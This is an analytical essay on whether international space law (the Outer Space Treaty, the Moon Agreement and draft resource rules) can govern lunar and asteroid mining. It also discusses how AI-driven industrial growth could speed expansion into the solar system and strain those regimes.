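The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to a treaty to perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a non-party without its consent. The Moon Agreement's parties and the International Seabed Authority's members therefore cannot impose their rules on the United States, which has joined neither.

Customary law can still bind a state that hasn't joined the regime, but probably only to the ban on claiming territory, because almost no state practice supports priority rights or a duty to share proceeds. Some lawyers have argued that a treaty about a whole region, such as the Antarctic Treaty, can create an "objective regime" that all states must respect. The drafters of the Vienna Convention left that idea out, so it would be a weak legal basis for a registry of lunar mines.

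### Leaving on a year's notice

Any party may leave the Outer Space Treaty under Article XVI, or the Moon Agreement under Article 20, by giving written notice. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice is received, and neither article requires a reason. A lunar mine would probably take much longer than a year to build, so a government could give notice when it approved the project and be out of the treaty before the mine produced any ice.

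Under the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any obligations it has under international law independently of that treaty. If the ban on claiming territory is customary law, it would still bind a state that withdrew. The United States would have particular trouble arguing that it had always objected to the ban, since it protested against Colombia's orbital claim as recently as 2025. The duty to report under Article XI would be easier to escape, because states have rarely reported, which makes it hard to argue that the duty is customary.

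It is less clear who can take the United States out of a treaty, because the Constitution has no procedure for leaving one. Presidents have sometimes acted alone and sometimes with Congress, as the Georgetown lawyer David Koplow writes in a guest post, *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Krepon, 2020). Lintaro Donovan, who wants the United States to leave the Outer Space Treaty, argues in Blaze Media's *Trump's space order shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go* that the courts would be unlikely to interfere. He cites *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 case that the Supreme Court dismissed. He writes that the Court found such disputes unsuitable for judges, but only four of the nine justices took that view. His conclusion is still probably right, since neither Congress nor the courts stopped President Bush from leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

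### How a state's duty reaches a company

International law does not directly bind companies, as the International Institute of Space Law notes, so states have to apply Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty to them through national licences. In the crater example, A can put a condition in the company's licence, then fine the company or revoke the licence if it disobeys. If A leaves the condition out, A may be in breach of the treaty even though the company has broken no law.

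The system therefore depends heavily on a few licensing offices, especially the American ones. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) report in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that the United States accounted for more than half of launches to low Earth orbit in 2025. They argue that the US government is already yielding on supervision to the commercial operators that launch from its territory.

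A company could also look for a country outside the Outer Space Treaty, which about 75 UN members have not joined. This would be of limited help, because the company would still need a rocket to launch its equipment. Article VII of the treaty makes a state liable for damage if it launches an object, pays for the launch or provides the launch site, so the launching country has a reason to check what is on board. A company avoiding the Moon Agreement faces no similar obstacle, because most countries with large rockets never joined it.

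### Whether anyone would notice

No international agency inspects activities in space. B may visit the company's installations under Article XII, but only if it can reach them.

Cameras in lunar orbit are a more practical check. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed landers on the surface, and an American camera on South Korea's Danuri orbiter can photograph permanently shadowed craters by the faint light their walls reflect. B could probably discover a large mine this way even if A never announced it. But a photograph does not show how much ice is in the tanks or what the company earned from it, so rules about a mine's location will be much easier to check than limits on tonnage or a duty to share profits.

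Other countries would need reports to learn about some activities. According to the International Institute of Space Law, states commonly disclose civil and scientific missions but rarely military ones, and they typically describe only the civilian side of missions that have both uses. Companies may also resist publishing information that would help competitors, such as surveys of ice deposits.

To improve reporting under Article XI, delegates reached general agreement in April 2026 on a draft template for reports and discussed a possible repository for them, according to a United Nations transcript. But the UN's outer space office has lost staff and money while its workload has grown. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that the office is struggling even to keep the register of space objects up to date. A mining registry would need more reliable funding.

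### What a breach would cost

There is no international court dedicated to space disputes, and the International Court of Justice can hear one only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, in advance or for that case. Otherwise, an injured state can protest, stop cooperating or take countermeasures, which means suspending a duty it owes to the offending state.

States do sometimes pay for damage. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

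That case fell under the part of the 1972 Liability Convention most favourable to victims, which makes the launching state pay for damage on Earth whether or not it was at fault. For damage in space, the victim must prove fault, which Sandler considers essentially impossible because states have never agreed on a standard of care. B might have a good case if the company's drill hit its rover, but negligence would be harder to prove if dust gradually ruined B's instruments. The convention also defines damage as injury to people or property, so B could not claim under it if the company took all the ice, because B never owned the ice.

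The table applies the four tests to the Outer Space Treaty and the three attempts at resource rules, as things stand in December 2026.

| | Legal duty | Actors covered | Breach noticed | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Yes, but vague on resources | 118 states, including all major space powers; companies through licences | Territorial claims and large mines, yes; failure to consult, sometimes | Compensation for some damage; otherwise mostly political |
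| Moon Agreement | Yes, including a duty to set up a regime | 17 states, without the United States, Russia or China | Much the same, with somewhat stronger reporting duties | Mostly political, and leaving is easy |
| Building blocks | No | Nobody, unless a state copies them into law | No registry or monitoring body exists | None at present |
| UN draft principles | No, and the text is unfinished | Nobody yet | No text in force to compare with conduct | None at present |

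The Outer Space Treaty does best because so many states have joined it, but they disagree about what it requires of miners. COPUOS members were still arguing over national mining laws in 2025, according to the National Space Society's *NSS COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025). It is hard to penalize a government for breaking a rule when dozens of others endorse its reading of that rule.

### How soft law can harden

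The building blocks and the UN principles would create no legal duty even if every state praised them. They could become binding without a new treaty, and the rules on space debris are an example of how.

In 2007 COPUOS adopted voluntary guidelines on space debris, one of which advises operators to move satellites out of the geostationary region when their missions end. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses communications satellites in the United States, requires operators to explain how they will dispose of their satellites. DISH, a satellite television company, promised to raise its EchoStar-7 satellite 300 kilometres above its operating orbit. In 2022 the satellite ran short of fuel, and DISH left it only about 120 kilometres above that orbit. The following year DISH admitted liability and agreed to pay $150,000, the FCC's first penalty over space debris.

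A company had made an enforceable promise to follow a practice that is voluntary for states. COPUOS deserves only part of the credit, because the FCC adopted its main debris rules in 2004, three years before the UN guidelines, and both drew on guidelines that the major space agencies had agreed in 2002. The agencies' technical work probably mattered more than the later consensus in COPUOS. The penalty was small compared with the price of a satellite, and the United States can still repeal the rule.

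The UN stage can still help spread a practice to countries that did not invent it. Hasan Abbas, the Pakistani delegate, told Open Lunar that COPUOS principles can move into guidelines and best practices and then shape national rules, gradually leaving less room for conflicting interpretations. States also share their debris rules in a compendium that the Czech Republic helped start, according to a United Nations transcript. A country writing its first licensing law can copy from it.

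The building blocks' rules on safety reviews and public notice could become binding in the same way. A limit on how much ice one company may take would be harder to establish, because debris rules benefit every operator, while this limit would cost the company money and might drive it to another country.

Contracts could also make rules binding. The European Space Agency requires its suppliers to meet debris standards, and a space agency that buys lunar water could likewise require the seller to respect safety zones. A court could enforce that term like any other. Lenders and insurers could ask for similar promises. These terms would not bind a company that sells to someone else and pays for its own mine.

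The third route, a later agreement on what a treaty means, would apply to governments. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account any later agreement between the parties about its interpretation. If the parties to the Outer Space Treaty agreed that "due regard" requires six months' notice before mining starts, that agreement would make an existing duty more specific. The UN working group's principles could in theory do this for several articles, but it would be difficult if the final text keeps the bracketed disclaimer of legal force.

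### Whether states follow UN guidelines

The best recent test of soft law that has not become binding is the guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space activities, which COPUOS adopted by consensus in 2019. They cover matters such as sharing data and avoiding collisions. Sandler found in interviews that states endorse the guidelines widely but apply them unevenly. Officials at several national space agencies told him that they decide what to implement based more on a pragmatic "cost-benefit" assessment than on a sense of legal obligation.

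Sandler does not give the number of interviews or any figures on compliance, so the evidence is limited. It is credible, however, because officials would normally prefer to say that their agencies follow the guidelines. The guidelines may still have an effect. A written standard can make a measure easier to adopt, and an agency that weighs the effort against the benefit will often find that avoiding a collision is worth it.

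States are also finding it hard to turn the guidelines into routine practice. One guideline calls for operators' contact details and information about their spacecraft, and another calls for operators to check for possible collisions throughout a controlled flight. Martinez reports that in June 2026, seven years after COPUOS adopted both, an expert group still could not agree on recommendations for applying them. Many operators may be doing these things anyway, but these requests are among the easiest to accept, because an operator that ignores them puts its own satellite at risk. Following voluntary principles on mining would sometimes mean that a company gave up ice or money, and a cost-benefit assessment would then often favor ignoring them.

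### A conference of the parties

In December 2025 Sandler proposed giving the 1967 Outer Space Treaty a conference of the parties, a regular meeting at which a treaty's members review it and agree on how to apply it. Such conferences are common in environmental law. The International Court of Justice indicated in its 2025 opinion on climate change that decisions of the UN climate conference may count as subsequent agreements under the Vienna Convention. A space conference could clarify the Outer Space Treaty in the same way, without amending it each time.

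Sandler would start where states already largely agree. The conference might, for example, adopt the 2019 guidelines as an authoritative interpretation of "due regard", or define what "continuing supervision" of a company involves. It could take up harder questions later. He suggests it might affirm that resource extraction is lawful only with due regard for other parties' interests, perhaps with some benefit sharing.

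To create the conference, the parties would have to add an article to the treaty. Any party may propose an amendment, but it takes effect only after a majority of the parties, now 60 states, accept it, and it applies only to those that do. The conference's later decisions would not need ratification, which is one of the main attractions for the United States, though the amendment itself would probably need the Senate's consent.

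Sandler's draft article lets the conference adopt technical standards and guidelines by consensus, but denies it any power to "amend or add to the rights and obligations" of the parties. This limit would reassure governments worried about their sovereignty, but a government that regretted a decision could easily justify ignoring it by arguing that the conference had created a new obligation and exceeded its powers.

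The strongest objection, which Sandler acknowledges, is that one state could block everything. Many parties have no space programme and could use their veto in an unrelated dispute. In June 2026, for example, COPUOS failed to adopt the report of its own session, which left the committee and its subcommittees without an agreed agenda or schedule for 2027. According to Martinez, delegates had argued, among other things, over the American wish to replace "developing countries" with "countries in special situations". Governments accept some COPUOS texts because they are voluntary, so delegates would probably be even more careful about wording at a conference whose texts had legal force.

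Sandler replies that the climate conferences also work by consensus and have still produced a large body of rules since 1992, while space law has hardly changed. He adds that climate policy requires states to transform their economies, whereas space mainly needs shared rules of conduct. This argument is persuasive for collision warnings and advance notice, but much less so for dividing a scarce ice deposit.

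### The record of the 1967 treaty

The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan doubt that the Outer Space Treaty can withstand growing military and commercial pressure. They write that it has "neither real enforcement teeth nor a mechanism to definitively resolve disputes", and they compare it to the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the Second World War. They still call the treaty "our best option to date".

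They are right about enforcement, but states have kept the treaty's main prohibitions better than this comparison suggests. No state has annexed any part of the Moon, and none of the 118 parties has withdrawn. In 1969, Congress required NASA to plant only American flags on missions funded by Congress, but specified in the same law that the flag was not a claim of sovereignty. Sandler calls the space treaties the only rules that spacefaring nations "universally and consistently observe", but this is too generous because those nations rarely report under Article XI.

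The ban on weapons has come under more strain. In September 2026 the United States admitted for the first time that it had placed weapons in space, according to IFLScience's *The US Has Admitted For The First Time That It Placed Weapons* (2026). Placing weapons in space does not in itself breach Article IV, which bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but allows conventional ones. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied any plan to put one in orbit, but it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. A government that denies breaking a rule still sees some disadvantage in admitting it, so the denial is modest evidence that the rule has force.

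This record is less reassuring about mining. For most of the past six decades nobody had a profitable use for a piece of the Moon, so states gave up almost nothing by respecting Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. They have been much less diligent about duties that take some effort, such as reporting and consultation. No powerful state has yet been in a position to gain a great deal by breaking the treaty.

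Donovan thinks the United States should leave the treaty before that happens. He argues in Blaze Media that it prevents Americans from owning territory in space but fails to restrain Russia and China, and that sovereignty would give companies a secure right to mine. Most of his evidence that rivals ignore the treaty concerns anti-satellite weapons and the suspected Russian programme. The treaty never banned many anti-satellite weapons, and the Russian programme would breach Article IV only if Russia placed the weapon in orbit.

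He accepts that other countries might follow the United States out. Something similar happened with the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over each other's military sites. The United States left in November 2020, and in June 2021 Russia's president signed a law to withdraw (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*).

A general exit from the Outer Space Treaty would undermine the security that Donovan wants for miners. If two states left, and customary law did not stop them, each could declare the same crater its territory and sell a company title to the ice. Neither state would have to recognise the other's claim, so a company could hold a valid American-style deed from one state while the other state's company mined the same ice.

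## How fast AI could drive expansion into the solar system

States have kept to the main rules of the Outer Space Treaty during decades when almost nothing in space was worth taking. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, think AI could end that period quickly. Their argument, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), runs as follows:

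- AI does the work of human researchers, so technology advances much faster.
- Robots and automated factories build more robots and factories without waiting for workers.
- Industry grows until it is worth moving into space, which has far more energy and material than Earth.
- The first country or company to make that move keeps its lead.

The conclusion needs every step, and the evidence gets thinner further down the list.

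### AI that does research

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, so that capabilities rise very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year. They also estimate that, in early 2025, the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the amount of work the same hardware could do was growing about tenfold a year. Together, these rates mean that the total work AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

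Discoveries would not grow in proportion to research effort, because the easy ones are made first and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. After allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in ten years would take a 600-fold increase in research effort. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, so they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They give roughly even odds that AI would improve its own software in an accelerating loop.

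The main difficulty is that some experiments can't be sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, replace some with simulations, and advance quickly in fields that need few of them. This argument is stronger for computing than for space mining. Somebody has to run a drill on the Moon to learn whether it survives years of lunar dust, and engineers have little data on the Moon's polar ice to build a simulation with.

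In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match human researchers within two decades. Some forecasters now expect this much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Developing a lunar mine would involve much longer tasks, lasting years.

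*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) agrees that AI is transformative and expects its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argues that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. In space, for example, the owner of a machine built to dig on the Moon first needs a launch licence, a place on a rocket, investors and probably a customer, and a better design does not remove any of these requirements. The argument is a good reason to expect delay but a weaker reason to expect that expansion will never happen, since a government that feared losing a race could waive many of its own procedures.

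### Factories that build factories

Industry today cannot grow much faster than its workforce, however good its designs are. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks what would happen if AI and robots could do all the work. He estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks.

To find how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses US government tables that record what about 400 industries buy from one another and how much equipment each one holds. The method comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. If nobody consumes anything, each year's output *x* has to cover materials used up (*Ax*), worn-out equipment (*Dx*) and new equipment for growth (*gBx*):

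*x = Ax + Dx + gBx*

The largest growth rate *g* that balances this equation for every industry is the fastest rate at which the whole economy can copy itself. For example, if an economy has a single industry that uses half its output for materials and repairs and has equipment worth ten months (0.83 years) of output, then *g* is 0.5 divided by 0.83, or 0.6 a year, and the economy doubles in about fourteen months.

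Binder's real tables give similar results. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his more technical account, includes poorer ores, costlier energy and construction delays. It estimates doubling times of nine to fourteen months if machines run nearly all the time and owners reinvest everything, and as much as 2.2 years if people consume a large share of the output. These figures assume no technology beyond what is needed to replace human labour.

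Growth would start more slowly. Today's economy has few capable robots and too few machine tools to build many more, so Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years.

One objection is that some tasks will be hard to automate. Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could do them, so if people still had to handle one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This reply works for tasks that many people can learn, but less well for specialized ones, such as maintaining a chip factory's most delicate equipment.

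Governments might also forbid or slow the build-out. Binder thinks that would eventually fail because any country that allowed it would become vastly richer. He may be right over a span of decades, but his tables cannot show how long the restrictions would last. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

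Binder's tables also give no doubling time for a factory on the Moon, because they describe American industry, which has air, water, roads and nearby suppliers. Engineers have very little experience of making things from local material beyond Earth. MOXIE, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover, made only 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023.

### Room for growth on Earth

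Industry would not have to expand into space soon. People use energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar farms on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times present consumption. They note that industry has used only a small fraction of the accessible iron, copper, aluminium and silicon.

A hundredfold increase is nearly seven doublings. By then, a country that began its industrial explosion a few years before everyone else could be overwhelmingly richer and better armed, even if it had not mined any asteroids. In that case, the contest that MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about would be decided on Earth, and the winner would also gain control of space.

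Waste heat is one reason industry might leave Earth before sunlight runs short. If nuclear plants supplied a hundred times today's energy use, their waste heat alone would warm the planet roughly as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Solar farms mostly avoid this problem, since the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need land or sea that others may own or want to protect.

Some companies might also move into space early for convenience. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) found that a solar panel in a suitable orbit yields three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground, and its owner does not have to wait years for a grid connection. The first large industry in space could therefore appear while Earth still has plenty of room. At first it would consist of equipment launched from Earth and use no space resources,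 unless sunlight counts as one.

### Doubling until the Sun runs out

The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give Earth's share as two-billionths, but it is closer to half a billionth.) An economy that already used all the sunlight reaching Earth could double its energy use about 31 times (2^31 is about 2.1 billion) before it needed the Sun's whole output. Starting from today's consumption adds about 13 doublings, for a total of 44.

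| Stage | Doublings | If each takes a year | If each takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's energy use to all sunlight reaching Earth | 13 | 13 years | 3¼ years |
| All sunlight reaching Earth to the Sun's whole output | 31 | 31 years | 7¾ years |
| Total | 44 | 44 years | 11 years |

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. No economy has ever sustained such growth for 44 doublings, and the calculation leaves out transport time. A spacecraft on an ordinary route takes seven months or more to reach Mars, so an industry that doubled every three months could not depend on deliveries from Earth and would have to make nearly everything on site.

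The result depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Starting with ten times as much energy would save only about three doublings, but a doubling time of ten years would stretch the whole process to 440 years. Most of the Sun's output would be claimed late in the process. Ten doublings before the end, the collectors would gather only a thousandth of it, which is still about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

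### Whether the first mover would keep its lead

Binder points out that a two-year head start gives four times the production in an economy that doubles every year, and 256 times in one that doubles every three months. If two otherwise equal rivals started two years apart and grew at the same rate until they were using all the Sun's energy, the leader would end with 80 per cent of it in the first case and over 99 per cent in the second.

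On Earth, a leader eventually fills its own territory and has to trade, conquer or stop expanding, which gives others time to catch up. In space, a leader could keep expanding without buying territory or fighting for it, because no one owns it. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that a country or company with a billionfold increase in energy could outgrow and dominate the others without military action. This is the best reason to think a lead in space would last longer than most industrial leads have.

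MacAskill and Moorhouse's historical example is less convincing. Russia used better military technology to expand its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and it still benefits from the land it kept. But Spain and Britain also used superior technology to seize enormous territories, and they lost nearly all of them.

The calculation also assumes that the second country never learns faster than the first. Latecomers can copy designs, hire engineers, steal software and skip the leader's mistakes. If the leader doubled every year and a latecomer starting two years behind doubled every nine months, the latecomer would catch up about six years after it started, long before either reached the Sun's full output.

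Rivals might not wait that long. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought (2026) discusses jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites as ways to fight back against a country that dominated space. It also lists first-mover advantages that are more practical than the Russian example: scarce orbital slots, more chances to test and improve equipment, experience with space robots, and material already in space that doesn't need launching. Most of these help a leader move faster, but only taking the scarce slots directly leaves less for a rival. Occupying the sunlit ridges near the lunar poles would do the same.

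### Who can launch

The same podcast discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its largest rocket, is flying regularly. By the consultancy BryceTech's count, SpaceX launched about 86 per cent of the world's payload mass between January 2024 and June 2025, or roughly 2,980 of 3,460 tonnes.

If everyone else stayed at that level, SpaceX would need to launch about sixteen times as much to reach 99 per cent, or about four Starship flights a week at 150 tonnes each. The estimate is plausible if Starship works as planned, though SpaceX would need more flights if its rivals grew too.

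Starship is not yet at that stage. It first attempted to reach orbit in September, on its fourteenth flight (Kite, 2026, *SpaceX preps Starship Flight 14 for historic first orbital test launch Monday*). The next flight, on 13 November, reached orbit and released 26 Starlink communications satellites. SpaceX had planned to recover both stages, but EconoTimes' *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf* (2026) reports that a problem forced the booster to come down in the Gulf of Mexico. The flight therefore did not demonstrate full reuse, which the cheap launches depend on.

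Forethought estimated earlier in the year that launching a kilogram cost about $1,500, and that Starship could bring this down to about $93 if each booster and ship flew ten times. It expected SpaceX's competitors to stay several years behind. China's Long March 9, designed to lift 150 tonnes, is due to fly in 2030 at the earliest, and Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes.

Launch sites could hold SpaceX back even if Starship works. Starships launched from Texas and Florida into polar orbits would pass dangerously close to large cities, and Scientific American describes the company's purchase of land in Louisiana as a way to avoid this. A trade group warns of severe bottlenecks by the end of the decade in a report summarised in Ex Terra's *U.S. Launch Capacity Could Fall Short as Satellite Demand Surges* (2026). The group wants more public investment in launch sites, and its report explores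 scenarios rather than predicting demand (Commercial Space Federation, 2026).

Rockets alone could not move much of the economy into space. A thousand Starship flights a year would lift about 150,000 tonnes, less than a ten-thousandth of the steel the world makes each year. Launch capacity would matter mainly at the start, because it determines who can land the first machines. After that, growth would depend on how much of each new machine, by weight, the existing machines could make from local material. Computer chips would probably be shipped from Earth the longest, because they are light and very hard to make.

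### Plans for orbit and the Moon

Orbital data centres are the best-funded plan. SpaceX has asked US regulators for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, and Google announced its own project, Suncatcher, in November 2025. Much less has been launched, and Forethought's main example of working hardware is a Chinese constellation of 12 satellites that has run one of Alibaba's AI models in orbit.

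Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has predicted that space will be the cheapest place for AI within about three years. Forethought thinks data centres in orbit could cost the same as those on the ground once launches cost about $100 a kilogram. But it thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first. Even its slow scenario has about three Starship flights a day in 2031. A commenter on Forethought's podcast about the report put the chance of either launches at $100 a kilogram or daily flights by 2032 below 5 per cent. Scepticism about the flight rate seems reasonable, given that Starship made only a handful of flights in 2026.

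The plans for the Moon are bigger and further off. In February 2026 Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had shifted its focus from Mars to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thought possible within ten years. He has also reportedly suggested building some of the AI satellites there (Space4Peace, *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*). His dates deserve little weight, since about a decade ago he said that SpaceX would have a rocket able to carry people to Mars by 2025 (E&E News, *The future of space business depends on a rocket*).

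China's programme has kept closer to its announced dates. It has brought back samples from the near and far sides of the Moon, and it aims to land astronauts there by 2030. Its robotic Chang'e-8 mission, planned for around 2029, will test ways of making building material from lunar soil, and its planned research station with Russia would follow in the 2030s. That schedule does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Neither China nor SpaceX has yet produced any water, fuel or metal on the Moon.

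## Whether any of the regimes would hold during rapid expansion

The Moon Agreement, the building blocks and the UN draft principles all assume that people will have years to adjust the rules as space mining develops. Rapid expansion would take away much of that time. Rules meant for a crater would also have to cover whole asteroids, one country might get far ahead, and machines would do most of the work.

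There is very little research on how these texts would work during rapid expansion. *Space governance*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that fewer than five people study space governance with the very long term in mind. Judgements about whether a particular clause would hold are therefore mostly inferred from its wording.

### How much industry could grow during the talks

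The Moon Agreement entered into force fourteen years after Argentina's 1970 draft. The Hague group took about four years, and the UN working group will have taken six if it finishes in 2027. The table shows how much an economy would grow in those periods. A 20-year doubling time means growth of 3.5 per cent a year.

| Text | Time taken | Doubling every 20 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months |
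|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Agreement | 14 years | 1.6 times | 16,000 times | 56 doublings |
| Building blocks | 4 years | 1.15 times | 16 times | 65,000 times |
| UN principles | 6 years | 1.2 times | 64 times | 17 million times |

For comparison, about 44 doublings separate today's energy use from the Sun's whole output.

The UN will have taken ten years, rather than six, to get from an agenda item to non-binding principles. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026) traces the topic to a Belgian proposal that put it on the Legal Subcommittee's agenda in 2017. When Belgium and Greece proposed a working group in 2019, some delegations replied that existing law was sufficient and that such a group could hinder innovation.

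The table makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Much of the early growth would happen on Earth, so an economy could become 16 times larger without any mining in space. States can also move faster when the leading powers want a result. In 1966, delegates agreed on the Outer Space Treaty within months of receiving the two superpowers' drafts.

AI might speed up the talks as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought imagine AI delegates that bargain using confidential information, report only the agreed deal and forget everything else. But they warn that superintelligence would not necessarily make treaties much quicker to negotiate. The warning fits COPUOS, where governments' unwillingness to agree causes more delay than drafting does. The Secure World Foundation reports that the June 2026 session ended without a schedule for 2027, and that the committee gave its Italian chair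 until October to find one that members would accept.

### If mining became feasible within months

The parties to the Moon Agreement must set up a regime when exploitation "is about to become feasible". If AI-designed robots went from failing their tests to producing cheap water in six months, the parties would have to set up a regime that Jakhu and colleagues expected to take 10 to 20 years to negotiate.

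If the Agreement imposes a moratorium on mining, its 17 parties would have to wait while companies from other countries took the best sites. If it allows mining in the meantime, the parties' own companies could compete for those sites, and negotiators would later divide whatever was left. Neither outcome would be the orderly development that Article 11 provides for.

The Moon Agreement commits its parties to set up a regime for exploiting lunar resources when exploitation is "about to become feasible", so they could act on a credible forecast of rapid progress without waiting for a working mine. A review conference needs the support of only a majority of the parties, so no single government could block it. The conference would still lack the United States, China and Russia, which are not parties, but it could produce a draft while those countries had little mining to protect.

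The building blocks' step-by-step approach has a similar weakness. An industry that doubled every three months would grow 16-fold during a one-year review, and regulators would be writing rules for a form of the industry that no longer existed.

### Rules for a crater, applied to asteroids and sunlight

The three texts deal mostly with activities at individual sites. Under them, an operator should limit its safety zone, avoid interference and clean up afterwards. An operator could follow all of these rules at each of a million sites and still take nearly all the resources.

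The Moon Agreement has the broadest coverage, and other parties could cite its call for rational management against someone who dismantled Mercury. But it sets no numerical limit on how much anyone may take and has no formula for sharing sunlight.

Sunlight is the larger omission, because most of the growth would come from it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill estimates that an agreement not to seize unclaimed space resources could reduce the maximum size industry eventually reaches by a factor of about a billion.

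The building blocks cover sunlight only from "unique and scarce locations". That limit works for a ridge near a lunar crater but not for a swarm of collectors around the Sun, because the first million collectors can each use an ordinary orbit with plenty of room nearby. The orbits become scarce only when the swarm is nearly complete, and by then its owner already has the energy. The bracketed UN definition is worse for this purpose, since it would leave out solar energy altogether. A complainant would have to rely on Article II of the Outer Space Treaty and argue that filling every useful orbit amounts to appropriation "by means of use or occupation".

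MacAskill recommends promoting norms for small-scale uses that would also work well at a large scale, which is a useful test for the UN draft. A limit on the share of a deposit that one operator may take would still help if a company opened a million mines, but a rule that safety zones be no larger than necessary would not, because a million zones of that size could cover most of the good ground.

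### Whether priority rights would slow a rush

The building blocks' priority rights could reduce the pressure to land first. A company that had registered rights to half a crater would not need to rush equipment there to keep others out, and its competitors could see what remained available.

The rights would also start a race to register claims. A company with good AI could survey thousands of asteroids and file claims on all of them in a week, and the blocks set no limit on how many claims a company may hold. The time limit would do little to help latecomers. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about 33,000-fold during a fifteen-year right, and access to the site might no longer matter by the time the right expired.

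A deadline for starting work at a registered site, like the one for satellite frequencies, could backfire during rapid expansion. If American companies had nearly all the world's launch capacity, almost nobody else could meet the deadline. A registry without one would at least let a country or company reserve a site before it had a rocket.

A better design would combine short-term rights with a limit on the share of good sites that companies from any one country, including their foreign subsidiaries, may hold. The phrase "maximum area" in the building blocks could be a starting point, but the Hague group applied it to a single right, so negotiators would have to add the national limit.

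### A leader with no need to bargain

A country far ahead of the others could reject new rules or withdraw from an existing treaty with a year's notice, and its rivals would have little to threaten it with. The best time to agree on limits is therefore before anyone knows which country will lead.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates the case for a deal with an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating. Without a deal, the winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. With a deal, each would get 5,000. If both countries value each tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so the deal is far better for both.

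The same assumption shows when the deal would stop being attractive. A country with probability *p* of winning is indifferent between gambling and sharing when:

*10,000^p = 5,000*

This gives *p* ≈ 0.92. A country that put its chance of winning above 92 per cent would refuse an even split, though it might accept a larger share.

These figures depend on governments being quite risk-averse and agreeing on the odds, but real governments may each believe they will win. The model is still a good argument for bargaining early, but none of the three texts contains a bargain of this kind. Even the Moon Agreement, which promises equitable sharing, leaves the shares to be decided later.

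A country might also keep its promise while it and its rival were evenly matched, then break it after pulling ahead. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements* suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace and punish small violations, as long as each could see what the other was doing and no single violation was decisive. The UN draft's reporting rules would make it a little easier for countries to see what others were doing, but nothing in the draft would keep a single violation from being decisive.

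### Who answers for the machines

Signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so nobody on Earth could stop a drill on Mars in time to prevent an accident. The delay from the Moon is just over a second, but a company with a million robots there could not have people watching each one.

Mining organisations already want machines that work alone. In 2025 the China Association for Science and Technology named space mining one of its top ten industrial technology challenges. *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (2026), a paper by the team that proposed the topic, interprets the selection as a national commitment to making autonomous operations commercially feasible.

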